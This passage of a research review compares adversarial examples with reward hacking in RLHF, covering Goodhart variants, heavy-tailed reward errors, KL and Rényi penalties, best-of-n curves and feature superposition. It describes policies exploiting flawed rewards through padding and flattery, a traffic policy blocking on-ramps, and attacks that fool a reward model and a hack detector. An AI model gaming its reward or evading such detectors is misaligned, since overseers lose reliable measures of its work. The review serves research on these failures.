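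| Work | What "adversarial" requires | An attack on a classifier | RLHF on a flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Garrabrant | A second agent with different goals | Yes, if there is an attacker | Only if the policy counts as such an agent |
| Gao and colleagues | A policy that actively manipulates the proxy | Not covered | Not in the models they studied |
| Belenky and colleagues | An optimiser that exploits the gap | Yes | Yes |

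Belenky and colleagues' definition covers both failures, but it is too broad to distinguish cases of reward hacking, because an optimiser exploits the gap in almost all of them. It also covers an attack they ran on their own detector, a small neural network that scores how likely a record is to contain a hack. They built a short sequence of text fragments that the detector scored at 0.003, and a search program with no goals of its own raised the score to 0.877 by swapping a single fragment.

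Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect offers a stricter way to treat the policy as an adversary. In that model, the agent has a goal before the regulator arrives, and the incentive is added to it:

$$G_A^{\text{new}} = G_A^{\text{old}} + M_R$$

RLHF fits the adversarial variant if the policy already had its own aims before training. If everything the policy pursues comes from the reward, there is no second agent. Most definitions of reward hacking don't require a second agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward while the true reward gets worse. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) goes further and contrasts exploitation that emerges from optimisation with exploitation that adversarial inputs elicit.

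*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the cases by behaviour instead. In its "Goodhart regime", an agent moves effort from qualities the evaluator doesn't check to ones it does. In its "Campbell regime", named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent produces work that is harder for the evaluator to judge accurately. The paper presents its account of the Campbell regime as conjecture, but the distinction doesn't depend on motives. Padding an answer fits the Goodhart regime, while the attacked panda image fits the Campbell regime, as would a policy that learned to write persuasive arguments for false conclusions.

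### Does Goodhart's law need an adversary?

Some alignment researchers reject the comparison between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law because only adversarial examples involve an attacker, who looks for inputs on which the model does badly. An AI system optimising a proxy looks for a high score, and may or may not land on an input that the proxy misjudges. On this view, the two have little in common except that a model makes mistakes in both.

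In a hypothetical case, a classifier is right 99% of the time, and an attacker has another that is right 99.9% of the time, with unrelated errors. When the two disagree, the attacker's is right about ten times in eleven, so the attacker can find the weaker model's errors by looking for disagreements. Only a perfectly accurate classifier is fully protected against this.

The argument shows that errors always exist, but not where they are. Searching for disagreements finds errors at their ordinary rate, about one input in a hundred. But Goodfellow and colleagues' attack found an error close to most of the handwritten digits they tried. The network's ordinary accuracy did not indicate that errors would be so close to most digits.

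Searches with no hostile purpose can also find bizarre errors, which counts against a more hopeful view that assigns the two failures to different variants. On that view, adversarial examples belong to the adversarial variant, and an AI pursuing a flawed idea of what people want belongs to the extremal one. Finding the most bizarre errors may take a hostile search, so systems without enemies would rarely encounter them. One way to test this is to find the picture that a classifier rates as most cat-like and see whether it looks like a cat. Researchers have run similar searches to see what a network responds to, and they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns unless they add constraints to keep the picture natural. Trabucco and colleagues searched for better proteins and robots, also with no hostile purpose, and their searches led to designs that fooled the network.

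Searching for the highest score is therefore enough, at least when the search can follow the gradient and edit its input freely. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* similarly argues that, for AI systems that help to train or oversee others, the "adversary" may in practice be just the standard training algorithm. RLHF can neither follow the gradient nor edit its input freely, so the hopeful view may still hold for the strangest errors, though not for padding or flattery.

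*Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) argues that small-perturbation attacks matter mainly as a proof of concept, showing that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes. The post adds that people can search for mistakes without meaning to, for instance when a company tests thousands of inputs and keeps those that earn the most clicks. One reader agreed that this was optimisation of a flawed measure but asked what it had to do with tiny changes to pictures. The link is weak, because choosing among a few thousand candidates finds errors that are fairly common among them, and a precise pattern across 150,000 pixel values is too rare to be one of them.

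Other writers think the adversary is essential. *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) quotes with approval the view that what matters about an adversarial example is that "an adversary supplied it", and treats upcoding, in which doctors bill for costlier services than they provided, as at least a precursor to adversarial examples. Upcoding is also a textbook example of the cobra effect. In *Ironing out the squiggles*, by contrast, adversarial examples matter for what they reveal about the model, whether or not anyone expects an attack. For example, a classifier that seems to recognise birds may have learned a different category that includes many obvious non-birds.

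Intent does affect the direction of the search. In the linear example, training along $w$ improves the true objective a little, while an attacker who moves along the error $e$ leaves it unchanged. An attacker who also wants to lower the true objective can move along $e - v$, which lowers it by 0.375 for each rise of 3 in the proxy.

Training reinforces whatever raises the proxy score, whether through a real improvement or an error in the proxy. An attacker discards the real improvements, so a given gain in the proxy score does more harm when an adversary produces it. But all three exploit an error that was in the proxy before they began.

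### The training loss as a proxy

Developers want a classifier to see what people see, but the proxy they train it on is its loss on a fixed set of labelled pictures. *Review and Outlook*, a researcher's blog post, argues that adversarial examples come from Goodhart's law at this stage. On this account, the classifier hacks its reward during training by finding shortcuts that lower the loss, including non-robust features, and an attacker later exploits these shortcuts.

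Goodhart's law is a stretch here, because accuracy on ordinary photographs continues to improve as training lowers the loss. The shortcut is at most an example of the causal variant, since a texture may accompany a label in photographs without making the label correct.

The argument helps match the parts of the two problems. Training a reward model on human choices corresponds to training the classifier, since both produce a flawed score. Training the policy corresponds to attacking the classifier, since both search for inputs that score too high. Comparing the policy with the classifier, as if both were being exploited, mixes up the two stages.

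The post adds that researchers repeated the mistake when they made resistance to small changes a target in its own right. According to the post, adversarial training is the only defence that has worked, and it taught researchers almost nothing about larger changes, other types of change or language models.

### From labels to remedies

The labels are most useful when they help predict which remedies will work. Gao and colleagues considered pausing RLHF several times to collect new human comparisons and train a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total movement $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$, where $\beta$ comes from their formula for reinforcement learning. Using four rounds instead of one would add about $1.39\beta d$. The new comparisons reduce the extremal loss because they come from the region the policy has moved into,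 but the regressional loss stays the same.

Adversarial training relies on the same idea, since it adds correct labels where the attacker's search leads. If both failures are extremal, training data from wherever the search goes should help with both, which is a modest reason to expect a shared remedy. It wouldn't help with flattery, however many rounds the developer ran, because raters who like flattery would keep rewarding it.

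A shared label doesn't show that two failures share a cause, partly because researchers use the labels loosely. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies "regressional" to a correlation that breaks down at the optimum, although in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of that variant, a higher proxy keeps bringing a higher true objective. Even when used consistently, "extremal" means only that the proxy fails under unfamiliar conditions. The racing boat's points and the wind gauge both fail this way for unrelated reasons, with no neural network doing the scoring. A reward model and an image classifier might also both fail this way for unrelated reasons.

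## When does more optimisation of a proxy make the true result worse?

Whether a proxy fails mildly or badly under optimisation depends on its errors: how large they get, how rare the large ones are, and whether they favour bad answers. The simplest model is the one behind regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is the true objective plus a random error:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Here $M$ is an answer's proxy score, $G$ its true value and $\xi$ the error. Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. Because the error is independent of $G$, the covariance of $G$ and $M$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(G)$. Let $b = \mathrm{Var}(G)/(\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi))$. The remainder $G - bM$ then has zero covariance with $M$, which for jointly normal variables means that it is independent of $M$. Its average is zero whatever the score, so

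$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\; m$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average, and one that scores 8 has a true value of 4.

### Choosing the best of n answers

In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measure optimisation as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the distribution of kept answers and that of the original model.

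The table gives the average result for two invented proxies. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. For the light-tailed proxy, $G$ and $\xi$ are both normal with standard deviation 1. The heavy-tailed proxy is the same, except that one answer in 1,000 also gets a bonus, regardless of its quality. The bonus is at least 20 and exceeds $20t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for any $t \ge 1$, so its distribution is heavy-tailed.

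| $n$ | KL divergence | Light tail: proxy | Light tail: true value | Heavy tail: proxy | Heavy tail: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 23 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 58 | 0.1 |

With the heavy-tailed proxy, any answer with a bonus beats every answer without one. Bonuses are unrelated to quality, so the winner is then roughly average in quality. The chance that at least one answer has a bonus is about 10% with 100 answers and 63% with 1,000. The winner's true value therefore peaks at about 1.6, somewhere between 100 and 200 answers, and then falls almost to zero as the number of answers grows.

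The light-tailed proxy is safe to optimise in this way, but an attacker could still exploit it. Among 10,000 answers, the one with the largest error has an error of about 3.9 and, on average, a true value of zero. Choosing by proxy score usually selects a good answer instead, but an attacker who could tell error from quality would pick the one with the largest error.

### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

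El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the correlation between $M$ and $G$ changes among the highest-scoring candidates as selection becomes stricter. They call the effect *weak* if the correlation goes to about zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm. Assuming that the error is independent of the true value, they found:

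- **Both normal.** The correlation fades very slowly, and the true value keeps rising.
- **True value between 0 and 1, exponential error.** The true value rises to a plateau and stays there.
- **True value between 0 and 1, power-law error.** The true value rises, then falls back to the average it had before any selection.
- **Both power laws.** The proxy stays useful if the true value has the heavier tail. If the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation turns negative.

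When errors follow a power law, the true result falls because the very highest scores tend to belong to poorer candidates. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach a very high score, and power-law errors that pass a higher threshold also overshoot it by more on average.

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller top fraction than roughly $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be harmful, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true value before selection. At a correlation of 0.9, this limit is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A reward model that agrees well with people on ordinary answers may therefore still be poor at picking the best of 1,000 answers.

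If a proxy's error depends on the true value, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, yet optimising the proxy drives the true value towards minus infinity. This happens because the error's tail is heaviest for the worst candidates, so the most extreme proxy scores come from them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, examined dependence more generally. If the true value and the error are jointly normal and the true value varies more, correlation between them changes how fast the true value rises but doesn't make it fall. In another of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the true value is small. There, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, so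 the weight of the tail alone doesn't measure the danger.

These results are about averages over many candidates. They apply to an attack on a classifier only if the distribution of attacked pictures is specified, and the usual definition of an adversarial example doesn't include one. A classifier can have a correlation of 0.99995 with human judgment over all photographs and still misclassify an altered version of each one, because the altered versions almost never occur among photographs.

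### When a KL penalty works

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty may not protect a policy from errors in its reward if the rewards of the starting policy's answers are heavy-tailed. In that case, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof moves a small amount of probability onto answers with enormous rewards. For example, suppose an answer's reward under the old policy exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. For some large $t$, a new policy gives answers with rewards above $t$ a total probability of $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the old one.

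| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | Rise in average reward | KL divergence | Order-2 Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

In the last row, 99.999% of answers come from the same distribution as before, so if the extra reward is all error, the true value has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning that the policy earns an enormous proxy reward but has no more true value than the starting policy. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

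Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. They add that even with heavy tails, the catastrophic policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them. Developers can also rule out these policies by capping the reward, although a cap can distort the objective. For instance, capping a stock-trading agent's rewards would remove its incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

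Another option is to base the penalty on a different divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed the *Rényi divergence*. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The order-2 Rényi divergence averages that ratio first and then takes the logarithm, so an answer that has become trillions of times more probable greatly increases the penalty even if the policy rarely gives it. In the table, the Rényi divergence grows as the exploit becomes more extreme, while the KL divergence shrinks. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

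Catastrophic Goodhart resembles an adversarial attack in that the outcome depends on a few extreme inputs. But it requires scores with a heavy tail, which a classifier's confidence can't have because it can't exceed 100%. The panda attack succeeds anyway, so catastrophic Goodhart doesn't describe it.

### Using an attack to measure the tail

Kwa and colleagues first used random sampling to test whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. It also scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Those results were less clear, with one outlier that might suggest a heavy tail.

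Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an attack to search for the strings that Starling scored highest. They used a faster version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. The method uses the model's gradient to suggest token swaps, tries them out, and keeps those that work.

The best string scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and gain about 0.026 in average reward. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same KL divergence.

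This is direct evidence that one failure can occur without the other. The search found an input that Starling overrates, but training with a KL penalty would give a policy almost no incentive to produce it. The tail of the scores predicts whether such strings will matter in training, and here they would not. The evidence comes from only one search method on one reward model, and a stronger search might find higher scores. The experiment also measured only the tail of the scores, because it could not observe the errors.

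Zhang and colleagues compared penalties during training in two settings, one with rewards they had made heavy-tailed and one with token-level attacks on the reward. In both, higher-order Rényi penalties limited the inflated scores better than a KL penalty did and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward. These penalties worked by restricting the policy and did not make the reward model harder to fool.

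### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues had measured overoptimisation in 2022, before most of this theory existed. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies trained on those labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it followed

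$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with different fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and reaches zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

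Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold rewards. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar result. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods, partly because a very small, well-aimed change to a policy can greatly change its behaviour.

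The falling curves are hard to reconcile with the theory, because Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, and light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause a fall. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality, because answers with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

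Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, showed how dependence can produce the fall without any heavy tail. They considered problems with right and wrong answers, where the reward model's scores follow one normal distribution for right answers (mean $\mu_c$, standard deviation $\sigma_c$) and another for wrong ones ($\mu_w$, $\sigma_w$). If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

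$$n^\star = e^{k^2/2}, \qquad k = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

Suppose a reward model's scores average 1 for right answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 for wrong answers. The crossover comes at about 7 answers if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. A small difference in the spread of wrong answers' scores therefore determines whether best-of-n is useful.

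Recent experiments have found the same curve. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for several reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared a learned verifier with an exact check that runs the candidate solution. As the number of candidates grew, the gold reward rose steadily to 0.83 with the exact check. With the learned verifier, it peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. The search method was the same, so the fall came from the verifier's errors.

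In Yano and colleagues' model, the wrong answers that get selected are ones the reward model scores far too highly, which makes them similar to adversarial examples. But they must be common enough to appear in a sample of $n$, whereas an attacker who can construct an input needs only one such input to exist.

### Knowing when to stop

If the true objective rises before it falls, a developer could stop at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from their geometric account, in which training moves through a flat-sided set of possible behaviours and turns whenever it meets a side. The developer must choose an angle $\theta$ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If training moves at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most $\phi + \theta$. The true reward is certain to rise only while $\phi + \theta$ is below 90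 degrees, or equivalently while $\cos\phi > \sin\theta$. Because $\cos\phi$ is the proxy's current rate of increase divided by its fastest possible rate, the rule is to stop when this ratio drops below $\sin\theta$. For $\theta = 30$ degrees, training should stop once the proxy is rising at half its fastest possible rate.

The rule prevented every fall in the simulations, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall.

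Yano and colleagues estimate the stopping point from the scores alone, without labels. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores of sampled answers, assume that the higher one belongs to the right answers, and calculate $n^\star$. The assumption fails for questions on which the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers, so that the developer can keep sampling.

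Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance when more optimisation will start to make the true result worse, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation set on principle. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives this some formal support. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, while a suitable proxy can still be useful to an agent with limited capabilities. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction shows that the curve can be regular enough to extrapolate, but they fitted it to a gold reward, which developers of real systems lack.

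*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation of the proxy increases: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a developer would be wrong to stop at the first decline, because the true reward would later rise.

An attack on a classifier usually has no early phase that improves the true result, because the first step already pushes the picture towards the wrong label without making it look any more like what that label describes. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule would miss the attack, because it treats a slowing rise in the proxy as the warning sign, and an attacked score rises very steeply over a short distance. Ackermann and colleagues penalised that steepness in their defence against reward hacking. Their method addresses sharp errors in a learned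 score, while the stopping rule addresses a steady difference in direction between two simple rewards.

### Correlation that breaks under optimisation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by the same pattern. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

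The definition leads to a guarantee. If $r$ is the correlation under the base policy, and each gain is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$, the *chi-squared divergence*, is the ratio of new to old probability, averaged under the new policy, minus one. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of $1 + \chi^2$. If the bracket is positive, the true reward has improved.

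The guarantee is strong for policies close to the base policy and very weak for extreme ones. The policy that always gives a one-in-a-million answer has a KL divergence of only 13.8 but a $\chi^2$ of about a million. With $r = 0.9$, the proxy would have to rise by about 436 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this result in five environments. In the RLHF environment, the true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after training with no penalty. With the best KL penalty it was 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty it was 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

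The choice of what the penalty compared mattered more than the choice of divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalising changes in individual doses gave no improvement over the base policy, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in both the doses and how often the patient reached each glucose level closed most of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

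The panda attack meets half of this definition. In ordinary photographs, a classifier's "gibbon" score correlates with what people see, and the correlation breaks when someone optimises the score. But the altered photographs show as many gibbons as before, so the true reward stays the same instead of falling below the baseline. By this definition, the attack isn't reward hacking.

### Errors that do no harm

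A policy trained on a flawed reward encounters only some of the reward's errors. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which errors matter when training follows the gradient of the average reward, using a simplified policy with a single prompt and a finite list of possible answers.

Overrating a bad answer can be harmful. But the error makes little difference if the answer still scores below the policy's initial average, because training generally moves probability away from such answers.

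Some errors in a proxy can improve the true result. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and every other answer −1. Suppose also that the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the correct rewards first makes the policy favour the mediocre answer, and it can stay there arbitrarily long. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier, giving partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one.

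The result most relevant to adversarial examples is Shang and colleagues' proof that errors on answers with a very low starting probability have almost no effect on training. This is partly because the policy rarely samples those answers, but even with exact gradients, each answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability. The strings an attacker looks for are therefore mostly harmless in training, at least for a while.

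The guarantee holds only if the starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. It also assumes a policy much simpler than a language model. In a language model, learning one answer can make many related answers more likely.

Shang and colleagues then used the theory to assess real reward models, ignoring ranking mistakes that training was unlikely to act on. Across 13 reward models and four language models, their measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable answers didn't consistently help, so those mistakes were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly.

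## What inside a neural network makes its scores exploitable?

Researchers have explained adversarial examples in three main ways: small changes to many parts of an input add up to a large change in the output, networks rely on patterns that predict well but that small changes to the input can disrupt, and networks store features in overlapping directions, so the features interfere with each other. If reward hacking has the same cause, at least one of these explanations should also predict the errors that policies exploit in reward models.

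### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the panda attack works because tiny changes add up across many pixel values. High dimensions also make errors hard to find by sampling. *Ironing out the squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere around it. After training on a million examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million test points. But its boundary between the spheres was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so parts of the boundary crossed one sphere or the other. This left some points on the wrong side, but random sampling almost never produced one.

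A reward model could have similar hidden errors and still agree with raters on millions of ordinary answers. But training may not exploit them, because the KL penalty limits how much the policy can gain from many tiny errors. Suppose an answer has 200 places where the starting policy picks between two equally likely wordings, and one wording always scores 0.01 higher for no good reason. Someone who can choose every word gains 1 point over picking at random. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under the penalty picks the higher-scoring wording only 55% of the time and gains 0.1 points.

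The result is different when the reward model has one large error instead of 200 small ones. In this example, the starting policy opens half its answers with a compliment, and the reward model overrates those answers by 2 points. A policy can again gain 1 point, and this time the best policy gains practically all of it by always opening with a compliment. Gaining the full point requires a KL divergence of 0.69, compared with 139 for the 200 wordings.

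Training with a KL penalty should therefore exploit a few large errors more readily than many small ones, whereas the fast gradient sign method exploits many small ones. Length is a partial exception because each extra sentence may add only a little reward, but a policy can add them all by learning a general tendency to write more.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the attacker's changes contain real evidence about the label. Their best-known experiment went as follows:

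1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labels the picture "cat".
3. Add the picture to a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The labels in the new training set look like nonsense to a person, but the new classifier correctly labeled 63.3% of test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained on the original pictures got 95.3% right, and guessing would get 10%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection, the figures were 87.9% with the nonsense labels and 96.6% with the original training set.

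In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule, so every dog was relabelled as the next class on the list. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would learn consistently wrong answers and fail on ordinary photographs. The new classifiers still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. They must have learned from the small changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also predict the class in unaltered photographs. *Ironing out the squiggles* describes training in this case as "too smart" rather than "too dumb". Separately trained networks would pick up the same patterns, which would explain why an attack on one often works on another.

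Length bias looks similar. Longer answers tend to be better, so a reward model that rewards length predicts raters' choices more accurately than one that ignores it. Singhal found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement. This loosely parallels the relabelling experiment, because in both cases a feature that people would call superficial provided much of the useful signal.

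But padding doesn't fit the definition of a non-robust feature, because a reader can see it. Length and the hidden pixel patterns are alike only in the broader sense that both predict the right answer without causing it. Any statistical predictor can pick up such features, even a linear regression with three inputs.

Flattery fits even less well, because it shifts the person's judgment along with the reward model's. A person looking at the altered dog would still say "dog", so the trainer can get the correct label by asking. But altered pictures can mislead people too. *Ironing out the squiggles* describes work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who attacked classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training. The changes needed to fool these classifiers were larger than usual but still much smaller than the typical difference between two photographs, and they also changed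 what people reported seeing in a brief glimpse. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. Making a model's perception more like its raters' therefore leaves it open to whatever misleads the raters.

### Features that share space

The third explanation starts from how a network stores information. Each layer holds a list of numbers, and many researchers think that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose a network nevertheless stores three features there, as arrows of length 1:

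$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = \left(\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To store an input, the network adds up the arrows of the features it contains. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the total with that feature's arrow. In the notation of Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the readout of feature $j$ is

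$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its arrow. The sum is the interference from all the other features.

| Features in the input | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the network treats a feature as present when its readout is above 0.6, it makes no mistakes on inputs with one feature. But it stores an input with B and C exactly as it stores A. If B and C almost never occur together in ordinary data, this overlap causes few errors there, but an attacker who can switch on both gets a false A every time. The directions of the features matter as well as the crowding, because if B and C pointed the opposite way, adding them would cancel A instead of imitating it.

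An attack on a real network can combine many slight overlaps. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 1 to the target's readout. Stevinson and colleagues see this as a refinement of Goodfellow and colleagues' account, in which linearity lets small changes add up. The refinement is that the arrangement of features determines which changes matter.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each one appears rarely, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 networks, the error an attacker could cause generally rose with the number of features stored per dimension, with one dip where the features formed pairs pointing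 in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Features in superposition should be harder to reconstruct accurately, and the autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. Attacked images also activated more features. In the network's last stage, an attack with many small steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, though the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

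Gorton and Lewis had no other hypothesis for why the autoencoders improved, but non-robust features could explain it. A classifier that has learned to ignore those features has less to store, so lower superposition could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. The relabelling experiment doesn't settle the matter, because Gorton and Lewis can explain it too. In their account, the altered dog activates combinations of useful features that interfere with "cat", and a new classifier can learn from those combinations.

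Stevinson and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they predicted individual attacks. In a small linear classifier where they knew the arrangement of features, they calculated the change to the input that should work best. Attacks found by gradient search pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions, and unrelated directions average about 0). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

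The arrangement also explained which attacks carried over to other networks. When the input features were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and an attack on one worked on another only 5% of the time. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and attacks carried over 98% of the time.

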